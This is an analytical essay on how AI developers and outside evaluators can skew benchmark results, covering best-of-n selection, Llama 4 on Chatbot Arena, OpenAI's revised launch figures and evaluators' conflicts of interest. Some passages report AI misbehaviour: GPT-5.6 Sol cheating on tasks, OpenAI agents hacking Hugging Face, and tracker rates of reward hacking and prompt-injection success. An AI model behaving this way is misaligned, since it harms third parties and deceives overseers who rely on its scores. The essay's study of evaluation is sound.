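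mₙ = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz,

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of z. Multiplying mₙ by the standard deviation gives the overstatement in points:

| Configurations tried | mₙ | Average overstatement at a standard deviation of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

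Five attempts give more than half the benefit of fifty. A standard deviation of 1.5 points is realistic for a single run, since the earlier GPQA Diamond example had one of 1.4 points. Scores on smaller tests would vary more.

An overstatement of two or three points can't account for a gap like the one over o3, but it can easily decide which developer ranks first. If one developer publishes the best of ten runs and a competitor with an equally good model publishes a single run, each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest. The developer with ten runs therefore ranks first ten times out of eleven.

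OpenAI says its scores are "the maximum at any effort", which is a selection of this kind, but the effort settings aren't equally good, because longer reasoning often helps. If the settings' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of σ, the highest score will exceed the average setting's score by mₙ√(σ² + τ²), and chance accounts for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that excess.

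When GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, its score depended heavily on the effort setting, so the highest score mostly reflects a real advantage of that setting. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores were within 3.2 points of one another, and the highest came from the third-strongest setting. That setting may well have come first by chance, although the highest score can't be overstated by more than a few points.

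OpenAI at least discloses the rule, so readers can allow for it. Comparisons are less reliable when the figures for other companies' models follow a different rule, such as reporting a single run at the default setting.

Averaging repeated runs greatly reduces the problem. If each of the ten configurations gets eight runs instead of one, the standard deviation of its average falls from 1.5 points to about 0.5, and publishing the best average overstates performance by only 0.8 points. Some developers do average their runs. According to *Llama 4*, the documentation for Meta's 2025 models, the company averaged several sets of answers on GPQA Diamond and a coding benchmark because results on these tests vary so much. This counts against the suspicion that developers always publish their luckiest run. But Meta's handling of the same models is also the clearest case of a developer choosing which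 model to show.

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. These are third-party results because the voters don't work for any developer. However, the developer decides which version of its model to enter.

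Meta launched Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for its Maverick model, and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second. When LMArena tested the Maverick that people could download, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. That version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

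Meta's announcement did call the version experimental. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions, and said that users were seeing uneven quality because hosting services were still setting the models up. Outsiders did make some early mistakes. Artificial Analysis at first rejected answers worded "The best answer is A", and when it began to accept them, its overall score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43. Maverick gained only one point. These early problems don't explain the fall from second place to 32nd, because Meta had entered a different model from the one it released.

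LeCun's later admission went beyond Chatbot Arena. He told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving Meta on bad terms to start his own company, so he had little reason to protect Meta. If he was right, no single model achieved all the scores that Meta published.

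### How much private testing can add

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million Chatbot Arena contests, along with contests collected from the site between January and March 2025. It found 27 unnamed Meta models on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main one. Developers could see these models' private scores and did not have to publish them, so Meta had many versions to choose from. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models and had complained to LMArena about how seldom visitors saw them. The paper declares this interest.

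LMArena first answered that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this ignores selection, because a company with dozens of private scores can release the version that did best, and the public never learns how the others scored.

To measure the benefit of entering a model many times, Singh and colleagues entered Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling LMArena that the two entries were identical. The entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but noise alone is enough for a developer to gain from entering a model many times.

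LMArena's objection to the size of the claimed benefit is more serious. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from twenty. These can't both be right, since more variants should give a larger gain. LMArena's own simulation, based on real voting data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 entries with 3,000 votes.

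A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure of 11 points for the part of the gain that comes from luck. Each vote between evenly matched models adds ¼ to the statistical information about the log odds, and one unit of log odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, rating points. After n votes against opponents with known ratings, the standard error is therefore about 2/√n in log odds, or 347/√n rating points. With 3,000 votes for each entry, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the best of 50 identical entries would be rated about 14 points too high.

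However, developers did not always have to wait for 3,000 votes. LMArena says it used to announce a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. A launch-day score could therefore be based entirely on the votes the developer had used to choose the model. If 27 identical entries received 2,000 votes each, the highest score would be about 15 points too high. That error would shrink to about 4 points if the model collected 6,000 more votes and LMArena pooled them all, but the launch publicity would be over by then.

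*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note presenting LMArena's side, divides a gain in score into the part due to luck and the part due to choosing a better variant. It argues that only the part due to luck counts as bias, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Another Cohere experiment allows a rough guess at the size of each part. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059.

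If that pair is typical, scores of competing candidates have a standard deviation of 38/√2, or about 27 points, and the best of twenty would beat the average by about 50. This matches the lower of the paper's two simulated figures. If the reported margins of error are 95% intervals, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 12 points. By the formula above, chance then accounts for 12²/27², or about a fifth, of the best candidate's lead. So roughly 10 of the 50 points would be luck and 40 would be a genuine difference in how much voters liked the answers. One pair of models is very weak evidence, but it suggests that the two sides were largely measuring different things.

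The 40-point gain is fair if voters reward what customers want, but Llama 4's results suggest that they don't always. When LMArena's ratings were adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth. A developer that picks its highest-rated version may therefore be picking the one with the most appealing layout.

Private entries also give developers data for training. When Cohere had three variants on the site instead of one, the share of users' prompts that it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this doesn't prove the model would gain on the real site, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed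 prompts and an AI judge. That is correct, but Singh and colleagues note that results on the two are highly correlated.

LMArena also denied favouring some companies over others. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for. It also said that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as for companies like xAI and OpenAI. Singh and colleagues saw no private entries from academic laboratories, and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. A small laboratory may also have just one model to enter.

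The site, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. In its reply to the paper, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of 30 April 2026, dropped that threshold, so any model with votes from before its release first gets a preliminary score. A developer that wants a rating for a model before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, a rule that a repeat of the Llama 4 episode would break. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different.

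When Arena tested a public model, the April policy still let the developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The version in force by October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer offers this option.

Both versions let developers test several unreleased variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena reports those results only to the developer. But once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has done neither, so readers still can't tell how many variants the developer of a top-ranked model tested privately.

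### The edits to the Astra announcement

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it up again later that afternoon. It first blamed a fault in its publishing software and then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. Several figures were different when the page returned. Forlini followed them through archived copies:

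| Test | Model | First figure | Changed to | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | no change | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
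| ExploitBench, OpenAI's internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | no reversal reported |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | no reversal reported |

Astra's score on a coding test also rose, from 57.7% to 57.9%.

The timing looks bad for OpenAI. Few people saw the first version, and the page most readers found on launch day had the halved hallucination rate and the lowest of the three mathematics scores for Fable 5.1.

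OpenAI told Forlini that it had "made fixes to ensure the numbers represent our best estimate of available model performance". It said it always checks evaluations before publication and that adjustments between draft and final version are normal. Separate research teams calculate the figures and send them to a central team, so mix-ups could easily happen. Chen, the benchmark researcher at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised either, because companies are usually still changing the checkpoint, the harness and the grading in the last days before a launch.

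The mathematics scores fit this explanation better than the drop of nearly ten points suggests. The FrontierMath figures in the table all match whole numbers of problems out of 41, which would mean that Astra solved 40 and Fable 5.1 solved 36, then 32, then 34. The drop was therefore probably four problems. If Fable had an even chance on ten of the 41 and always got the same result on the others, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 problems, so a difference of four would be unusual but not extraordinary.

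Chance can make two runs differ, but someone at OpenAI had to replace one figure with another. Forlini notes that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards, so OpenAI may have switched sources without running any tests itself. OpenAI could have settled the matter by stating in its announcement where each figure came from and why it had changed. Chen would like companies to explain such revisions routinely.

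The hallucination rate is harder to assess because OpenAI did not disclose how many questions the test has. Reuel and Hardy complained that the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, has "barely any details about the evaluation". A drop from 4.2% to 2% could easily be luck if the test has 100 questions, but that is very unlikely if it has 5,000. The rates for Astra and Sol fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and later returned to exactly their old values. This looks more like OpenAI changed its method and then changed it back than like two lucky runs.

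The ExploitBench edit shows a problem with reporting a model's best result at any setting. OpenAI said that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it was considering changing the figure back to 5.5%. The higher figure made Astra's improvement over Sol look slightly smaller, so the mistake did not favour the new model.

Together, the edits are weak evidence that OpenAI favoured Astra. Of those still in place on the second evening, one had lowered Fable's mathematics score by nearly 5 points, while two had raised Anthropic models' scores on the medical test by 1.5 and 1.9 points. OpenAI ran the medical test itself, so it could have lowered a competitor's score there more easily than anywhere else on the page. The episode does show how easily a developer can replace its published figures during a launch without telling readers.

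### Scores for competitors' models

Developers also choose where to get the scores for the models they compare with their own. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports for open-weight models, drawn at random from 64 eligible reports. For only 8 of the 40, the developers reran all the comparison models under one setup. For another 22, they copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Eight of the 40, not necessarily the same 8, included a third-party evaluation.

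Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every report separately to produce these counts. A third model settled their disagreements, and a program checked that each quoted passage appears in the report. No person has yet checked whether the models interpreted the passages correctly. The two models agreed on 82% to 93% of the reports, depending on the question, so a few reports could be in the wrong category. The finding that developers did not rerun every comparison model for most reports is still probably correct.

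The sample goes back to 2020, and only 26 of the reports date from 2024 or later. It leaves out closed models such as Astra, whose developers may behave differently. It also doesn't show developers' motives. Türkoğlu points out that copying is sometimes the only option, because a developer can't always run another company's model.

A copied score can mislead in either direction. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, the full-sized GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of the SWE-Bench Pro problems with a generic harness, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. If another company's model solved 54% with that company's own coding tool, it would trail GPT-5.4 by 3.7 points using OpenAI's figure, but lead by 3.5 points using the generic-harness figure. Both figures are genuine and public, so the company could compare them and choose the one that favours its own model.

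The direction of the bias therefore depends on where the copied score comes from. Scores from a competitor's own announcement were often obtained with that competitor's best harness and settings, which makes the copying developer's model look worse by comparison. Scores from an outside leaderboard may come from a plainer setup than the developer used for its own model, which makes that model look better, as in OpenAI's first presentation of o3.

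The benchmark may also have changed since the copied score was published. For example, OpenAI's 25.2% for o3 and results from the 290-problem version of FrontierMath come from different sets of problems. Comparing them would have favoured OpenAI's model, regardless of who copied the figure.

Rerunning every model under one setup removes these mismatches. The French developer Mistral said it did this for its Mistral 7B model, rerunning all benchmarks "with our own evaluation pipeline for fair comparison". But the developer running the tests then competes with most of the companies in the table. Mistral's engineers would have noticed quickly if their program had mishandled Mistral's answers, but perhaps less quickly if it had mishandled those of Meta's Llama.

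## The view that outside evaluators also have interests

Outside evaluators may have interests of their own, although using evaluators with no model to sell is the obvious way to keep developers from testing their competitors' models carelessly. An outside evaluator may need the developer's money, or its permission to see the model and publish the results. It may also work for a government that wants its own country's companies to win, or sell services to the companies it rates.

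Interests like these are easy to find, because nearly everyone who can test an advanced model has some tie to the industry or to a government. It is much harder to show that such an interest changed a published result. An evaluator that depends on a developer has a reason to be lenient, while one that needs publicity may gain from an alarming finding.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but the public didn't know this until OpenAI used the benchmark to present o3. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) says that OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. It argues that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

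That seems too strong, but the worry about training is serious. A model that has memorised the answers will score too highly no matter who runs the test, so a matching score from an outsider would be no reassurance. Only problems the developer has never seen can expose the memorising, so it mattered that Epoch AI had held some back.

Epoch AI's own test in April 2025 suggests the funding did little to distort the result. The released o3 solved about 10% of the problems, far below the score OpenAI had announced. A model that had memorised much of the set should have scored higher, and an evaluator trying to please its funder would probably not have published that figure in the month of the launch.

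The arrangement may still have helped OpenAI in ways that can't be seen in any score. If a funder can see problems that its competitors can't, its staff know what kinds of mathematics to prepare a model for, even if they keep their promise not to train on the problems themselves. The secrecy also meant that mathematicians and journalists first discussed FrontierMath without knowing who had paid for it. Branford and Kraft concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove.

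### Access and permission to publish

An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers can still depend on them in other ways. NPR reported that METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies, disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship" with them. METR also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict of interest policy.

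Such ties are hard to avoid. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

Outside evaluators depend on developers much more than developers depend on them. A developer can choose among evaluators, but an evaluator can get an unreleased model only from its developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

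In autumn 2026 the companies and the evaluators argued over these terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Both statements concerned embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over what such evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, a person familiar with the matter said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

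The companies say they are concerned that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

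Anthropic's answer therefore confirms part of the story, at least for new firms. OpenAI's position appears less restrictive, but how restrictive it is depends largely on what counts as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as its intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

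A right of approval can distort the public record even if every published report is honest. Suppose that a company commissions many equally careful reports, and that their verdicts follow a normal distribution. If the company blocks the least favourable share q, the average verdict of the published reports exceeds the average of all the reports by

φ(z) / (1 − q)

standard deviations, where φ is again the normal density and z is the point with a share q of the distribution below it. Blocking one report in ten raises the average by about 0.2 standard deviations, and blocking one in four raises it by about 0.4. This leaves out the evaluators who soften a report in advance because they expect a refusal.

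To prevent leaks, the negotiators also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If each company then had its own evaluators, a reader couldn't tell whether one model got a better report than another because it was safer or because its evaluators were more lenient.

The best evidence that dependence has affected an actual report, rather than just evaluators' incentives, comes from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. They investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their work at OpenAI was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

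OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The two groups said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that the report could deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this risk had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

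This candid admission shows that the worry affected the report. It doesn't show how much, since readers can't compare the published version with the one METR and Redwood would have written otherwise. Their motive was also more respectable than "conflict" suggests, because they seem to have feared that a harsher report would leave the public with fewer investigations in future.

METR relies on OpenAI for access to unreleased models, but it still published the unwelcome finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently. It is also open about the terms of its reviews. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5, done under an unpaid agreement. METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary and that METR approved the final text.

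That review was about whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and METR stated that its summary did not assess whether the model behaves as intended. A developer worried about one kind of result may gain more by inviting evaluators to study something else than by arguing over their wording, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did this.

### An evaluator that is also a business partner

Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, is also Anthropic's business partner. The two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and NPR reports that the partnership promotes the use of Anthropic's tools by businesses. Their press releases about the evaluation work did not mention the potential conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluations, but it is also discussing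 trial arrangements with nonprofits that would use their own money.

Accenture's evaluators have a conflict of interest, because finding a serious fault in Claude would damage a product that their colleagues help to sell. In an open letter mentioned by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators objected to letting any firm evaluate a company with which it does other substantial business. Reuters describes what appears to be the same letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories also asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

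Some of the evaluators behind the letter presumably compete with Accenture for this work, so they have an interest too, but their argument doesn't depend on it. A fairer defence of Accenture is that it is a large consultancy with many other clients. Losing Anthropic's business would hurt it less than losing access to unreleased models would hurt a small nonprofit, and it could lose work elsewhere if it became known for lenient reports. Marc Warner, who heads Faculty, the Accenture business in charge of the evaluations, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

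When Anthropic announced the appointment, the two sides were still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report, so the conflict of interest could not yet have affected any results. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator firm, its right to approve reports would apply to the evaluator with which it has the closest commercial ties, which would make a favourable report hard to interpret.

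### An American institute tests a Chinese model

CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put this open Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI read DeepSeek's own data as showing that V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out two months earlier.

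CAISI has a stake in the competition between the United States and China. NIST, its parent agency, calls it a key element in efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of China's leading models. CAISI is also the American AI industry's main government contact on testing.

It isn't obvious, though, which result would serve the government best. A wide gap would encourage buyers to choose American models, but a narrow one would help officials who want more money for AI or fewer restrictions on American companies.

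The two months are also CAISI's own estimate. DeepSeek writes in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that V4's results on reasoning tests suggest it trails the most advanced models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". It also concedes that V4 is slightly worse than the leading closed models as an agent. By DeepSeek's estimate, it and CAISI disagree by two to five months rather than six.

Only two of the nine tests CAISI ran on V4 also appear in DeepSeek's main comparison table. Both evaluators gave scores for Opus 4.6 as well:

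| Test | Model | DeepSeek | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | V4 Pro | 90.1% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | V4 Pro | 80.6% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% |

The GPQA Diamond scores agree almost exactly. CAISI ran V4 on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on this test to rule out faults in its setup. On the programming test, V4 did 6.6 points worse in CAISI's run and Opus 4.6 did 1.8 points worse. If we treat the drop for Opus as CAISI's general strictness, the remaining 4.8 points affect only the Chinese model.

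The 4.8-point difference could come from how the tests were run, as well as from DeepSeek favouring its own model or CAISI handicapping it. DeepSeek used an in-house harness with two tools and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI used a general-purpose agent with a fixed token budget, and says that differences like these tend to make its scores on this test lower than other evaluators'. DeepSeek mentions its in-house harness only in connection with its own models, so the Opus figure in its table may come from a different setup.

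Chance may also have contributed to the 4.8-point difference. If each of the four scores had the full standard error for 500 problems, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. That is an upper limit because the evaluators used the same problems, but a single comparison like this is still weak evidence of bias in either direction.

The programming gap contributes very little to the eight months anyway. To combine its tests, CAISI used a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance that model i solves task j is

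pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. It then converted ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 received 800 points, Opus 4.6 received 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, received 1260.

CAISI found V4 similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. If the American frontier rose from 800 to 1260 points in that time, it gained about 58 points a month. Replacing CAISI's 74% on SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek's 80.6% would multiply V4's odds of success on that test by about 1.46, which is equivalent to 69 points. But the test has only a tenth of the weight among the nine tests, so V4's overall rating would rise by about 7 points, or less than a week of progress. The calculation is crude because task difficulties vary, but even a rise five times as large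 would equal less than three weeks of progress.

Nearly all of the disagreement must therefore come from the choice of tests and the way CAISI combined them. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, and equal weight to each test within a field. The weights below follow from that rule for the nine tests it ran on V4:

| Test | Field | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Difference in points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
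| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46% | 32% | −14 | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% | −17 | 20% |
| PortBench | Programming | 60% | 44% | −16 | 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 79% | 74% | −5 | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% | −1 | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% | +2 | 10% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% | +5 | 6.7% |
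| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% | +1 | 6.7% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% | +2 | 6.7% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine tests and on 8 of the 21 tests in DeepSeek's table that have scores for both models, a slightly smaller share. CAISI's selection differs in the size of V4's losses on three tests, which carry half of the total weight. V4 trails Opus by an average of 7.7 points with CAISI's weights and would trail by 4.8 if all nine tests were weighted equally.

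A single measure of ability also hides how the gap between models varies by field. CAISI's formula assumes that one model's advantage over another, measured in log odds, is the same on every task. V4 was slightly ahead of Opus in mathematics and far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning, so the "eight months" figure averages quite different gaps. The published margin of error of 28 points, or about half a month, covers only uncertainty within the chosen tests.

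None of this shows that CAISI chose its tests badly. It committed to the overall set in advance, so it couldn't drop tests on which V4 did well. The set could still favour American models, especially since CAISI had evaluated earlier DeepSeek models and knew something about their weaknesses. But hacking, programming and abstract reasoning are reasonable things to measure, and DeepSeek was at least as free to choose tests that suited V4. CAISI was less careful in one chart caption, which describes the tests as those "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models".

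CAISI has one clear advantage over DeepSeek, which is that two of its tests, PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set, use material that isn't public, so developers have had little chance to train on it. V4 trailed Opus by 16 and 17 points on these two tests, and by far less on most of the public ones. The larger gaps could mean that DeepSeek tuned V4 to well-known benchmarks, or that V4 is weaker at these kinds of task. The hacking test slightly supports the second explanation, because V4 trailed by 14 points there too, although CAISI built that test from challenges on an existing training platform.

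CAISI wrote PortBench, a test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, and keeps it secret so that models can't be trained on it. This also means no outsider can run the test to check the score. The semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set is better in this respect because its owner, ARC Prize, has no stake in the contest between the two countries' governments.

Comparing an institute's results with a developer's would be most informative for hacking, because a developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous capability. DeepSeek's comparison table has no hacking test, so there is no DeepSeek figure to compare with CAISI's score of 32%. CAISI also tested V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated the full score with its statistical model, although this one test determines a fifth of the overall rating.

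CAISI published findings favourable to V4, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to make the model look bad. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven tests.

### Evaluators with something to sell

An evaluator can also gain from its findings. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests models and publishes the results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, and it also sells evaluations to developers. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* promises developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that accompanies a release. Such a company might be lenient with current or potential customers.

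The tracker's results allow a partial check, because Gray Swan developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, which makes open models as well as chips. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Across 15 kinds of attack, the success rate was 94.3%, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Nvidia's models were also among the worst for reward hacking, which means exploiting gaps in a test to get a high score without doing the task.

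The partnership evidently didn't get Nvidia a good rating on these measures. The significance of this depends on which tests the two companies wrote together. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the 12 joint tests brought the total to 17, so five came from elsewhere. If the prompt injection and reward hacking tests were among those five, Nvidia may have had no influence over them.

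The other results don't follow an obvious commercial pattern either. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates of reward hacking, including 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 had rates of 62.8% and 50.9%, though all four companies are the kind of large developer Gray Swan advertises to. Google had one of the worst models for reward hacking and the best model for prompt injection. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions.

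Nvidia's bad score is much weaker evidence that Gray Swan has no interest in finding faults. Besides evaluations, Gray Swan sells a form of safety training that it describes as "built for open-weights model builders", and the tracker found that open models were generally more vulnerable to prompt injection than closed ones. For example, 64.7% of attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded. A bad rating for open models could bring Gray Swan customers. The finding may still be correct, since a closed model's developer can add extra filters, and a slight bias in the test would be unlikely to produce rates as high as 94%.

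Nonprofits that study catastrophic risks can also gain attention and influence from frightening results, but they don't always seek it. METR could have promoted its highest time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cautioned readers about all three of its estimates. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and called this "really good news".

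## How to tell a directional difference from other differences

We can infer from an evaluator's interests which way its results might lean, but to find out whether they do, an analyst needs many comparisons and a rule for which results favour whom. The analyst has to set that rule before seeing the scores. A developer may gain from either a high or a low score on a hacking test, so an analyst who picked the direction afterwards could make almost any result look self-serving.

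### Signed gaps and the sign test

The simplest method pairs a developer's score with an outsider's score for the same model on the same version of a benchmark. The analyst subtracts the outsider's score from the developer's, or the reverse if lower scores are better, so that a positive gap always favours the developer. Averaging these gaps over all pairs gives the mean signed gap.

The direction of the gaps can't be determined from their size alone. Gaps of +5, −5, +5 and −5 points have the same average size as four gaps of +5, but only the second set favours one side. If two honest evaluators' scores differed only by chance, and the differences had a standard deviation of 5 points, the average size of the gap would still be about 4 points.

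The sign test uses only the direction of each gap. If nothing favours either side, a positive gap is as likely as a negative one, and the chance of k or more positive gaps among n is

Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. Ten or more positive gaps out of 12 would occur by chance 1.9% of the time. Analysts usually double this figure, here to 3.9%, because a lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising.

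Singapore's and South Korea's institutes ran the office-work tests separately, and neither had a product to sell, so their results are a useful trial of both methods. Singapore's success rates were higher in five of the six pairs, and the mean signed gap was 4.8 points. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time, so the sign test gives no reason to suspect a directional difference. Most of the mean comes from one gap of 23 points, and without that gap it falls to 1.1. If Singapore's 17 unfinished runs are counted as failures, the split becomes three to two with one tie, but the mean is still 3.6.

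A common problem is that an average rests on one or two extreme cases. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared leading models on ten public leaderboards and applied three checks to each lead. The lead had to be large enough relative to its variation across tasks, the leader had to win more than 60% of the tasks, and the lead had to remain after a fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. The same checks also work for comparing one evaluator's scores with another's.

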